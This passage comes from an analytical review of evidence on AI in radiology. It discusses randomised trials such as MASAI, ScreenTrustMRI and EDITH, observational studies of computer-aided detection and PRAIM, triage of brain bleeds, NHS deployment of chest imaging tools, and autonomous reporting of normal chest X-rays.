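Agarwal and colleagues calculated what would happen if a hospital divided the cases instead. After the AI has scored an X-ray for airspace opacity, a rule assigns it to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who can see the AI's prediction. The team priced a radiologist's reading at $10 and the AI's at nothing. If a missed finding costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, mostly without seeing the AI's prediction. That division produces fewer costly errors than having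 radiologists read everything, and saves $4.90 a case.

The reason for hiding the AI's prediction is that these radiologists used it badly. Radiologists who used it ideally would never do worse for having seen it. With such radiologists, and a missed finding priced at $10,000, the best rule would leave 21% of cases to the AI and give the rest to radiologists who can see its prediction. The recommendation that radiologists should work "next to as opposed to with AI" therefore depends on mistakes that better training might correct. It also depends on the tool, CheXpert, which dates from 2019 and gave only probabilities, without marking where on the image the findings were.

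A more serious limitation is that the calculation treats one finding at a time. If the AI decides about airspace opacity, a radiologist may still have to look at the same X-ray for a broken rib or a misplaced tube, and the hospital saves little. Breast screening suits the division better because it looks for one disease. Verboom's team tested a hybrid strategy there, in which AI decides the mammograms it is certain about and radiologists read the others. As Allegretto reports, it cut radiologists' workload by 38% without changing the rates of recall or cancer detection. (In the Swedish MASAI trial, the subject of HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading* (2026), AI helped decide whether one radiologist or two would read each mammogram.)

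If AI and radiologists divided the cases between them, radiologists would also see a different mix of cases from the one on which researchers measured their accuracy. Radiologists who know that the AI has already removed the easy mammograms may search the rest more carefully, or may call too many of them suspicious. Agarwal and colleagues do not account for this change in behavior in their calculation.

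## Randomised trials in patient care

Randomised trials can show how radiologists behave once AI has taken over part of their reading, which reader studies cannot. Researchers assign patients at random to care with AI or to the usual care, so two large groups should be alike in age, risk of disease and everything else that affects the outcome. If one group then does better by more than chance would explain, the difference is due to the AI, including any effect it had on the doctors.

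In a trial, unlike a reader study, researchers can also follow patients for years after their scans are read, to see who is called back, who has a biopsy and who falls ill. The result applies to the combination of the software, the rules for using it and the radiologists who worked with it. Trials are therefore the best evidence on claim 2, that AI improves results in real care. Most of the trial evidence comes from breast screening.

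### Overdiagnosis and interval cancers

A screening programme that finds more cancers does not necessarily help anyone. Some tumours grow so slowly that a woman would die of something else before noticing them. Detecting such a tumour is called overdiagnosis, and it can harm her because she may go through surgery, radiotherapy and years of worry for no benefit. Doctors cannot tell which women are overdiagnosed because they treat nearly every cancer they find, and so do not see how those cancers would have developed untreated.

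Comparing groups can reveal overdiagnosis. Suppose a new method finds 60 cancers in one group of women and the old method finds 50 in a similar group. If the ten extra cancers were dangerous and caught early, about ten more should appear in the second group over the next few years, through symptoms or at later screening rounds. If they never appear, the ten extra cancers were probably harmless.

Earlier technologies give reason for caution. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a study of older computer-aided detection. After screening clinics introduced it, they found 34% more in situ cancers, which have not spread beyond where they began and may never do so, but no more invasive cancers. Three-dimensional mammography also finds more cancers than ordinary mammography, but researchers have not convincingly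 shown that it reduces interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

The number of interval cancers is a better test of a screening method than the number of cancers it finds. Interval cancers generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening, and an overdiagnosed tumour would rarely have become one. If AI catches dangerous cancers early, fewer women should have an interval cancer in the following years. The measure is still a substitute for deaths from breast cancer. Those deaths are so uncommon over a few years that a trial would need far more women and much longer follow-up to compare them.

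### How the MASAI trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) was the first randomised trial of AI in mammography screening. It enrolled 105,934 women at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Only 0.2% of the women who came for screening declined to take part, so the participants closely resembled the women the programme normally screens.

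The hospital's image archive assigned each mammogram to a group after the technologist had taken it, and neither the woman nor the technologist knew the result. The 16 radiologists did know. Before each reading session they rolled a die to decide which group's mammograms they would read. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, and the second could see the first one's assessment. The other group had AI-supported screening:

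1. Transpara, a program from the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10.
2. One radiologist read the mammograms with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.
3. The radiologists could see the score while they read. If it was 8 or higher, they then switched on marks that showed suspicious spots.
4. The program flagged roughly the top 1% as extra high risk. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

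Radiologists in both groups could take a doubtful case to a meeting where two of them decided together.

In MASAI, Transpara determined how many radiologists would read each woman's mammogram and then advised them, but it never cleared or recalled a woman by itself. The trial therefore compared one or two radiologists using AI with two radiologists not using it, rather than AI with a radiologist.

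Lång and colleagues deliberately showed radiologists the scores. They expected radiologists to raise fewer false alarms when they knew that cancer was unlikely, and to miss fewer tumours when they knew that it was likely. They were trying to benefit from the same influence that had misled many readers in the laboratory.

### What MASAI found at screening

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports the latest figures on detection and workload. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest figures on those three measures.

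| | AI-supported screening | Double reading without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| of which invasive | 270 | 217 |
| of which in situ | 68 | 45 |
| False positives | 772 | 765 |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
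| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Radiologists with AI support found 29% more cancers (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), with only seven more false positives. That is about one extra false positive for every 11 extra cancers found, whereas Reader B in the earlier example had about 276 for each extra cancer. A more lenient threshold therefore cannot explain the gain.

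The difference was smaller, at 20%, in the first 80,000 women and narrowly missed statistical significance. Hernström and colleagues suggest it grew because the radiologists got better at using the AI or came to trust it more. Chance could also explain the increase.

The 44% fall in readings was an almost automatic result of the trial's rules. Each of the 53,043 women in the AI group had a first reading. A second radiologist read the 3,800 mammograms that the software scored 10 and the 368 it failed to score. Adding two readings for each of the 2,023 consensus meetings gives about 61,260, almost exactly the published total. AI saved work because 92% of the women had no second reading, and there is no sign in these figures that it made individual readings faster.

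Nobody measured the time saved. At the 50 mammograms an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, 48,444 fewer readings would save about 970 hours. Reading time may have fallen by less than 44%, because most of the second readings avoided were of low-risk mammograms, which are probably quicker to read.

Radiologists also often overruled the software. Among the first 80,000 women, it flagged 490 in the AI group as extra high risk. Radiologists recalled only 189 (39%) of them, despite their instructions, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Automatic recall would have sent another 301 women for tests and raised the false-positive rate by about half, unless many of them had cancers that the radiologists had missed.

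The low scores in the same analysis give some support to Mitchell Katz's plan to have radiologists look only at the mammograms that AI flags. About three quarters of the group, 30,464 women, had scores of 1 to 7, and radiologists found six of the group's 244 cancers among them. If no radiologist had looked at those mammograms, screening would have missed about 2.5% of the cancers it found. But MASAI did not test this plan, since a radiologist read the mammograms of all 30,464 women.

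### How many of the extra cancers mattered

AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers than double reading, 23 of them in situ. Hernström and colleagues emphasise that low-grade in situ tumours, which are the most likely to be harmless, did not increase. Each group had three. About half of the extra in situ cancers were high-grade, and these are likely to become invasive.

The extra invasive cancers are less reassuring, because 33 of the 53 were grade I, the least aggressive grade. The AI group also had 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, compared with six in the control group, but these numbers are small. The two groups had about the same number of cancers at stage 2 or above (73 with AI and 76 without), so almost all the extra cancers were at an early stage. One would expect this whether AI caught dangerous tumours sooner or found tumours that would never have grown. *European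 Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, takes the small invasive tumours as a sign of benefit rather than overdiagnosis. This may well be right, but the tumours' size alone does not prove it.

Interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds, help to separate the two explanations. The published rates correspond to 82 in the AI group and 93 in the control group. AI-supported screening found 76 more cancers, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. Apart from chance differences between the groups, the other 65 were cancers that radiologists would have found at a later round or that would never have caused harm. A woman whose cancer would have been found at the next round still benefits, because she can start treatment up to two years earlier. Results from that round should show how many women this applies to. If the control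 group then has more cancers than the AI group, much of the excess was early detection.

Until then, the increase in sensitivity is hard to interpret. Gommers and colleagues' sensitivity figures match the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus interval cancers, a formula that counts an overdiagnosed cancer as a success. If all 65 were harmless and were excluded, sensitivity in the AI group would be 76.9%, still above the control group's 73.8% but by less than half the published difference.

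### The interval cancer result

MASAI's primary outcome was interval cancers, and the team had calculated the trial's size for that outcome. The aim was to show that AI-supported screening was non-inferior, meaning not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance. Lång and colleagues had set the margin at 20% more interval cancers, after weighing these against the saving in work. The trial would therefore show non-inferiority only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the ratio of interval cancer rates between the two groups lay below 1.20.

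Gommers and colleagues reported an interval-cancer ratio of 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported screening narrowly met the non-inferiority margin. The result is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, or from about six fewer to about three more per 10,000 women. Someone who thinks nearly halving the readings does not justify three extra interval cancers could reject the margin while accepting the data.

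Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload*, reported a 12% reduction in interval cancers, although the headline wrongly suggests an increase. The European position paper points out that the difference was not statistically significant. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 1.2 million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a difference of this size. The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer interval cancers larger than 20 millimetres (38 against 48). These comparisons are only descriptive, but they also favour the AI group.

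Better reading could not have prevented most interval cancers. Lång and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists re-examined the previous mammogram and found highly suspicious signs in only 20% to 30% of cases. A 12% fall in interval cancers, if it is real, would be around half the reduction that a radiologist with hindsight could achieve.

MASAI gives good evidence that this arrangement saves radiologists a large amount of reading without much risk of more interval cancers. The evidence that it improves women's health is promising but incomplete. The trial also tested only one version of one program, on one manufacturer's machines, with radiologists from a single unit. Enrolment ended in December 2022 and the interval cancer result appeared in January 2026, by which time newer software was available. The team has kept the mammograms so that researchers can test later versions on them.

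### Using AI to choose women for MRI

ScreenTrustMRI, another Swedish trial, instead tested AI as a way to select women for an additional MRI scan. After radiologists had judged a mammogram normal, a program called AISmartDensity estimated the woman's risk. The team offered places to women with scores in the top 6.9%, then randomly chose which of those who accepted would have the scan, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, the trial's first paper.

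The final result, published in the Lancet on 30 November 2026, covers 1,315 women and 27 months of follow-up. The main outcome was "early detection failure", which meant an interval cancer, an invasive cancer larger than 15 millimetres or a cancer that had reached the lymph nodes. *Can AI Risk Prediction Optimize the Use of Supplemental MRI* (Hall, 2026) gives rates of 4.8 per 1,000 women with MRI and 26.1 without it. If the groups were about equal in size, roughly three women had this outcome with MRI and 17 without it, so the difference is large but the exact ratio is uncertain.

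Every woman in both groups of ScreenTrustMRI had a high AI score, so the trial tested the effect of MRI rather than of AI. Its researchers argue that AI selects women better than breast density does, and compare their result with that of DENSE, a Dutch trial that offered MRI to women with extremely dense breasts. MRI reduced interval cancers by 19.4 per 1,000 women in ScreenTrustMRI and by 4.1 in DENSE. The difference is suggestive, but nobody randomly assigned women to selection by AI or by breast density. Using AI this way also gave radiologists additional MRI scans to read and replaced none of them.

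### Chest X-rays, stroke and tuberculosis

Trials outside breast screening are much smaller than MASAI, and their results are more mixed. Two South Korean trials of AI on chest X-rays, run by overlapping teams, had opposite results. Ju Gang Nam and colleagues (2023), in *AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population*, randomised 10,476 people at a health-check centre. One of three experienced radiologists read each X-ray, with AI in one group only. The radiologists found lung nodules that needed action in 31 people in the AI group and 13 in the other. Eight people in the AI group turned out to have lung cancer that the radiologist had detected, compared with none in the other group. The proportion of needless referrals did not rise with AI.

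*Conventional Versus Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Interpretation of Chest Radiographs* (Eui Jin Hwang and colleagues, 2023) found no benefit from AI assistance. The trial randomised 3,576 patients who had come to an emergency department with acute respiratory symptoms. The trainee radiologists on duty who read the X-rays detected 67.2% of acute chest disease with AI and 66.0% without it, and their false-positive rates were 19.3% and 18.5%.

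A difference between the two tasks could explain these results. A small nodule in a healthy person is easy to overlook, and a mark on the image is enough to make a radiologist look again. In an emergency patient, the radiologist has usually seen the cloudy area already and has to decide whether it is pneumonia, fluid from heart failure or an old scar. A program that uses only the X-ray adds little to that decision. The null result is consistent with the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, which also found no average gain.

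AI may help in stroke care by saving time. In *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times* (2023), Juan Carlos Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues tested software that checks CT scans of the head and neck for a blocked large artery and alerts the stroke team by phone. Radiologists read the scans as before. Four hospitals in the Houston area switched the software on in a random order. Among 243 patients, the time from arrival to the start of the clot-removal procedure fell by 11 minutes (95% confidence interval 4 to 18), but patients did not leave hospital sooner. The hospitals introduced the alerts together with a group messaging system, so the improvement may owe as much to quicker communication as to image analysis.

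LungIMPACT, a trial in English hospitals, applies the same idea to lung cancer. AI moves suspicious chest X-rays up the reporting queue, and the trial measures the time to a CT scan and to a diagnosis. Faster reporting can shorten only the wait for the report, so patients who then wait weeks for a CT scan may gain very little.

Peter MacPherson and colleagues ran a trial without radiologists at a clinic in Blantyre, Malawi, described in *Computer-aided X-ray screening for tuberculosis and HIV testing among adults with cough in Malawi* (2021). They randomly assigned 1,462 adults to usual care, an HIV test, or an HIV test and a chest X-ray that software scored for tuberculosis. Patients with a high score had their sputum tested in a laboratory. Within 56 days, 15 of the 497 people in the X-ray group had started tuberculosis treatment, compared with 5 of the 473 who had usual care. The median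 wait for treatment was one day in the X-ray group and 11 days with usual care.

This supports a limited form of claim 3, that AI can read without a radiologist. The software looked for one disease, a laboratory test checked its positive results, and the alternative was usually no X-ray. The trial does not show how the software would have compared with a radiologist.

A cardiology trial compared AI with humans more directly on one measurement, and AI did better. In *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment* (2023), Bryan He and colleagues had either AI or a sonographer make the first estimate of how well the heart was pumping on 3,495 ultrasound examinations. Cardiologists then checked each estimate without knowing its source and made the final assessment. They substantially changed 16.8% of the AI's estimates and 27.2% of the sonographers'.

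### From double reading to single reading

MASAI's largest practical benefit, the fall in readings, depends on double reading. In the United States, usually only one radiologist reads each mammogram, so there is no second reading to remove. A US clinic that copied MASAI's rules would increase its workload, because it would have to add a second reader for the 7% of women at high risk. The clinic could reduce its workload only if AI read some mammograms alone, which MASAI did not test and US rules do not allow.

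The gain in detection might carry over better to settings where only one radiologist reads, and could be larger there. Lång and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. If that figure applied in Sweden, a single reader without AI would have found about 4.5 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under double reading and 6.4 with AI support. MASAI did not test this estimate, because it had no group with a single reader and no AI.

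Other differences could reduce the benefit. Swedish radiologists in the trial recalled about 2% of women, while US radiologists recall roughly 10%. Radiologists who recall more women may miss fewer of the cancers that AI would mark, and may also raise more false alarms in response to its marks. Eleven of MASAI's 16 radiologists read over 5,000 screening mammograms a year, far more than many US radiologists. US clinics also commonly use three-dimensional mammography and often screen women every year, which leaves less time for an interval cancer to develop.

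### Trials under way

The largest trial in progress is EDITH, in England. CNA reported its launch on 23 November 2026 in *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial*. The plan is to include about 660,000 women at some 30 centres, according to the trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). Each clinic day is randomly assigned to one of three arrangements:

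- Two human readers examine each mammogram, as now.
- One human reads first, and AI takes the place of the second reader.
- AI goes first and sends low-risk mammograms to one reader and high-risk ones to two, much as in MASAI.

The second arrangement will test Obermeyer and Emanuel's 2016 claim about replacing the second radiologist. At least one human will still read every mammogram, and humans will settle any disagreement about whether to recall a woman.

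The team will count AI as an improvement if it helps find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, and as acceptable on recalls if it adds no more than two per 1,000. The first analysis will come before the data on interval cancers are complete, so early headlines will probably again be about detection. Results on interval cancers over three years and on cancers found at the next screening round will follow. With about 220,000 women in each arrangement and several AI products in use, EDITH should give a more precise result than MASAI and depend less on a single program. The Royal College of Radiologists' *'Real potential but not a quick fix'* welcomes the trial but warns that it will not meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

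Randomised trials are also under way in Norway and Australia, according to ScienceBlog's *AI catches more breast cancers and cuts radiologist workload by nearly half*. PRISM, a US trial led by the University of California's Los Angeles and Davis campuses, is the most relevant trial for countries where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Seven academic medical centres will randomly assign hundreds of thousands of mammograms to one radiologist with AI or one without it, a comparison missing from MASAI. The researchers will measure cancer detection and recalls, and ask patients and radiologists how much they trust the software.

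## Observational studies of AI in routine use

Many hospitals and screening programmes started using AI without waiting for trials like EDITH and PRISM. Researchers have compared patients whose doctors used AI to read their scans with patients whose doctors didn't. These observational studies can include more patients than most trials, and they show how AI performs under ordinary working conditions. Their weakness is that nobody assigns the AI at random. A hospital that buys it early may have more specialists than one that doesn't, and radiologists who switch it on may differ from those who leave it off. Comparing one hospital before and after it adopts AI avoids these problems, but anything else that changed in the meantime could also explain the result.

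### Computer-aided detection, 1998 to 2015

The forecasters of 2016 could have consulted the precedent of computer-aided detection for mammography, which the FDA approved in 1998 after promising studies on test sets. Few clinics used it until 2002, when Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, raised its payment for the technology. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of screening mammograms in the Medicare population.

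A team led by Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, studied 429,345 mammograms taken at 43 US facilities between 1998 and 2002, a period in which seven of the facilities adopted computer-aided detection software. At those seven, specificity fell from 90.2% to 87.2% after adoption, and the biopsy rate rose by about 20%. Sensitivity rose from 80.4% to 84.0%, but only 156 women screened with the software had cancer, so chance could explain the increase. Radiologists found 4.2 cancers per 1,000 mammograms both before and after. Differences between facilities are less likely to explain the fall in specificity, because the seven adopters had higher specificity than the other 36 before they installed the software and lower specificity afterwards, although their patients and radiologists had hardly changed.

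By contrast, AuntMinnie's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity* reports that a group led by Gromet found the software made a single reader more sensitive, with only a small increase in recalls. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), a randomised trial of 31,057 women, tested whether one reader with the software could match two readers without it. Fenton's team had compared radiologists with and without the software, so it could do well in one comparison and poorly in the other.

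*Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) addressed two further possible objections to the study by Fenton's team: that it used film mammograms and that its radiologists were new to the software. The 2015 study covered 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software made no difference. Radiologists using the software found more in situ cancers (1.2 per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 0.9 without it) but no more invasive ones.

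Of the radiologists, 107 had read mammograms both with and without the software. Their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. This comparison removes differences between radiologists but not between their patients, and Lehman and colleagues advise caution because it covers only a subgroup. The lower sensitivity with the software fits the later eye-tracking experiment, in which readers looked less carefully at mammograms when AI had missed the cancer.

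False marks were a large part of the problem. Lehman and colleagues calculate that, on the most optimistic estimate, the software would help a radiologist find one extra cancer per 1,000 women while placing 2,000 to 4,000 false marks on their mammograms. The radiologist would have to dismiss all the false marks and still act on the correct one. The United States was spending over $400 million a year on the software.

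These results appeared in November 2015, less than a year before Hinton spoke in Toronto. By then computer-aided detection had done well on test sets, won approval and spread to most US screening clinics without making radiologists measurably more accurate. This record was a good reason to doubt that high scores on test images would soon change practice, but a weaker reason to doubt deep learning itself, which might produce far fewer false marks.

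### PRAIM: breast screening in Germany

A German study called PRAIM tested a deep-learning program designed to interrupt radiologists much less often. The study, published as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025), compared 260,739 women screened with AI support with 201,079 screened without it at 12 sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read every mammogram independently, and a conference settled any case that either found suspicious. A woman counted as screened with AI if at least one of her two radiologists had used it, and for 59% of the AI group only one had.

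The Berlin company Vara made the program, Vara MG, and Vara employees were among the study's authors. The program tagged about 57% of mammograms as normal in the radiologist's worklist. It also identified the most suspicious 1.5%, but showed an alert only if the radiologist had already judged the mammogram normal. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts and changed their minds after 1,077 of them, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, a much better rate than that of computer-aided detection. The authors say screening would otherwise have missed these 204 cancers, but the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

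The team estimated that radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Radiologists recalled slightly fewer women when they used AI, though chance could explain that difference.

These estimates depend heavily on a statistical correction. Radiologists chose for each mammogram whether to use the AI viewer, and before choosing they could see in its worklist which mammograms were tagged normal. Some read all the mammograms tagged normal in that viewer and then switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer lacked a useful zoom function. As a result, the group without AI contained more of the suspicious mammograms. The team learned of this during the study and had to change its planned analysis.

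The researchers estimated each mammogram's probability *e* of being in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether the program had tagged it normal. They then weighted mammograms in the AI group by 1 − *e* and the others by *e*. If a pair of radiologists used AI on 95% of a certain kind of mammogram, each of those counted for 0.05 and each of the remaining 5% counted for 0.95. This weighting gave the most influence to radiologists who often worked both with and without AI, and little to those who nearly always or almost never used it.

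| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, raw | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women, weighted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, raw | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled per 1,000, weighted | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Recalled women who had cancer, raw | 14.5% | 15.6% |
| Recalled women who had cancer, weighted | 17.9% | 14.9% |

In the raw figures, radiologists using AI recalled 16% more women than those not using it, and a smaller share of the recalled women had cancer. The weighting reversed both findings. This correction is reasonable because the raw groups were clearly not comparable, and the result held when the team tried other methods. A check with a placebo in place of the AI found almost no effect, as expected, but its confidence interval ran from about −10% to +12%, so some bias could remain. The weighting also treated all mammograms without a normal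 tag alike, although some were much more suspicious than others.

Possible overdiagnosis is a greater concern in PRAIM than in MASAI. In situ cancers accounted for 0.6 of the one extra cancer found per 1,000 women. The rate of in situ cancers rose by 68%, while the 8% rise in invasive cancers was not statistically significant. Data on interval cancers were still to come.

The study provides weaker evidence about time savings. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on mammograms with a normal tag and 67 seconds on the others, but the team could not measure reading times without AI. Normal mammograms are probably quicker to read even without the tag, so the tag may have saved much less than 28 seconds.

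### Denmark before and after AI

In November 2021, the screening programme in Denmark's Capital Region, which includes Copenhagen, began using one radiologist instead of two to read mammograms that Transpara, the AI program used in MASAI, scored as low risk. *Early Indicators of the Impact of Using AI in Mammography Screening*, by Lauritzen, Lillholm and colleagues, compared 60,751 women screened in the year before the change with 58,246 screened in the year after it. The number of readings fell by 33.5%. The detection rate rose from 0.70% to 0.82%, and the recall rate fell from 3.09% to 2.46%.

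Both improvements may have other explanations. Women in the second group had waited a median of 993 days since their previous screen, compared with 845 days in the first, so their tumours had about five more months to grow. *Experience with introduction of AI in Breast Cancer Screening*, a set of slides by the programme's head, Ilse Vejborg (2026), compares women who had waited equally long. Among those who had waited between 2.33 and 2.66 years, detection still rose from 0.64% to 0.96%, so the longer wait does not explain the whole increase. The recall rate was 2.5% in the screening round before the study, so the fall in recalls may be a return to normal after an unusual year.

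Recalls affect radiologists' workload as well as patients. Vejborg estimates that one diagnostic examination takes as much of a radiologist's time as 30 to 50 readings. AI saved 38,977 readings in Denmark. If it had raised the recall rate by one percentage point, the roughly 580 extra examinations would have used 45% to 75% of that saving. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* estimates that a rise in recalls from 3.2% to 5.5% would take more time than a programme would save by replacing one of its two readers with AI.

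A follow-up study by Lauritzen and others covers 270,974 women. It reports 36% fewer readings and a rise in detection from 6.5 to 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women. It also reports that the interval cancer ratio, the share of all known cancers that appeared between screening rounds, fell from 30.3% to 26.7%. These percentages are exactly 100% minus the reported sensitivities of 69.7% and 73.3%. The drop does not by itself show that AI prevented interval cancers, because the ratio falls whenever screening finds more cancers, even if just as many women have an interval cancer.

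The published figures work out to about 2.8 interval cancers per 1,000 women in both periods. If women in the AI period had more cancer at the start because they had waited longer, an unchanged rate could still be an improvement. But if most of the extra cancers had been about to cause symptoms, the rate should have fallen. *Early Results of Using AI in Mammography Screening for Breast Cancer* points out that there is no direct evidence yet that AI in screening improves survival.

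### Triage for bleeding in the brain

Time to a report is the natural measure for triage software. *Prospective Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Triage of Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Savage, Tanwar and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial tool at a single US centre. The tool detects bleeding in the brain. Radiologists read 3,716 head CT scans without it in May and June 2021, and 6,238 with it that autumn. A pop-up notified them when the tool detected a bleed.

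The tool brought no measurable benefit. Radiologists found 98.6% of bleeds without it and 98.9% with it, a difference that could be due to chance, while specificity fell from 99.8% to 99.3%. Software can improve accuracy very little when radiologists already find nearly every bleed. The average time to a report on a scan with bleeding was 147 minutes without the tool and 150 minutes with it.

Whether triage saves time seems to depend on how long scans would otherwise wait. *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes two studies of software that moved suspicious head scans up the queue. In one, the median wait for a report on flagged non-urgent scans fell from 512 minutes to 19. In the other, the average wait for flagged scans fell from 674 minutes to 70 for outpatients and from 390 to 352 for inpatients. It did not change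 significantly for emergency patients, whose scans radiologists presumably read first anyway. The occasional outpatient with an unexpected bleed therefore benefits most. Moving one scan forward also delays others, and these figures do not include that delay.

False alarms take time too. *Deep Learning to Detect Intracranial Hemorrhage in a National Teleradiology Program* (2024) evaluated a tool on 61,704 consecutive head CT scans at a company whose radiologists read scans remotely. According to Rad AI's *Enhancing Radiology Efficiency with AI*, the tool had a sensitivity of 75.6%, a specificity of 92.1% and a positive predictive value of 21.1%, so almost four in five alerts were false. Those figures imply that about 2.7% of the scans showed bleeding, compared with 21% at the centre that Savage and colleagues studied. If the tool had the same sensitivity and specificity at that centre, about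 72% of its alerts would have been correct.

*Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* reports that radiologists spent a median of 1 minute 14 seconds longer reading scans with a false alarm. For every 1,000 scans at the teleradiology company, the tool would correctly flag about 20 bleeds, miss about 7 and raise 77 false alarms, and the false alarms would add roughly an hour and a half of reading. Radiologists in another survey of teleradiology complained of false alarms and noticed little time saved, and a minority admitted looking less carefully at scans the AI had cleared.

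Studies that time only the software report much more favorable results. In *Diagnostic Accuracy and Time Efficiency of Artificial Intelligence for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection*, published in July 2026, AI took an average of 12 minutes to produce a result, compared with 71 minutes for radiologists. But 63% of the 375 patients had a bleed, far more than in ordinary practice, and a doctor would normally still have to check the AI's answer.

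### Installing chest imaging AI in the NHS

In July 2023 England's National Health Service (NHS) launched a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and CT scans to 66 of its 124 acute hospital trusts, the organisations that run its hospitals. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied the programme in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (2025). They interviewed 51 people involved, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

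The plan was to sign contracts by November 2023 and start using the tools that December. The first sites started in May 2024. AI was in use at 24 trusts by November 2024 and at 43 by June 2025, which left a third of the trusts without it 18 months after the planned start.

Practical and legal obstacles caused the delays, which had little to do with how well the software read images. Trusts had bought their image archives from different suppliers, so engineers often had to connect the same tool separately at each one. Each trust also had its own safety and data-protection procedures, and many would not or could not accept forms in another trust's format. Some companies that lost the bidding brought legal challenges. The project also needed help from doctors who were busy with winter patients, so the staff shortage that AI was meant to relieve slowed its introduction. Trusts with a dedicated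 project manager had an easier time.

Staff were told to finish their own assessment before looking at the AI's, and to give their own precedence. This protects against automation bias, but the AI's findings then cannot shorten the first reading and may add a step after it. Any time saved has to come from elsewhere, such as moving suspicious scans up the queue, which some of the tools did.

Ramsay and colleagues could not measure the effect on patients or costs because the tools had arrived too late. Seven of the ten networks of trusts in their study also struggled to supply the data that such an evaluation would need. *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics* sets out a second study that is meant to fill this gap. These problems suggest that forecasts based on the pace of research did not account for several years of contracting, cabling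 and committee work. They do not suggest that the tools don't work.

### Clearing normal scans without a radiologist

Every system described so far left the final decision to a radiologist. The most developed proposal for autonomous reading is narrower than the 2016 forecasts. Software would issue reports on normal chest X-rays and pass all others to people. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (Nash, Vaz and colleagues, 2026), the company Oxipit obtained the first European certification for this use. Its software may report an X-ray by itself only if it finds no abnormality. UK rules still require a human to sign the report.

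A developer of such a tool has to set its threshold so that it hardly ever clears a diseased patient, which limits how much work it can take over. Nash and colleagues cite studies with sensitivities above 99% but specificities of only 28% to 67%. If 6,000 of a hospital's 10,000 chest X-rays were normal, software with 99% sensitivity would wrongly clear 40 of the 4,000 abnormal ones. It would correctly clear 1,680 to 4,020 of the normal ones, so radiologists would be spared 17% to 41% of the X-rays. Whether 40 misses are acceptable depends on what the software missed and how many of the same X-rays a radiologist would have got wrong.

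The number of X-rays the software can clear also depends on how "normal" is defined, and there is no agreed standard. An old scar or a healed rib fracture may be unimportant to a doctor looking for pneumonia, but under a strict definition, X-rays with such findings aren't normal and the software can't clear them. Even a correct report of a normal X-ray can be inadequate, because a lifelong smoker with a cough and weight loss may need a CT scan whatever the X-ray shows.

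There is little evidence from routine autonomous use. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects*, a review from January 2026, finds that AI could identify over 40% of normal examinations on average, and cites a 43.7% reduction in costs in public health care. According to the review, large studies on real-world data are still lacking, and only a few countries have overcome the legal and practical barriers. European certification shows that a company may sell AI that reads X-rays autonomously, but it doesn't show how many X-rays the AI reads or how many diseases it misses.

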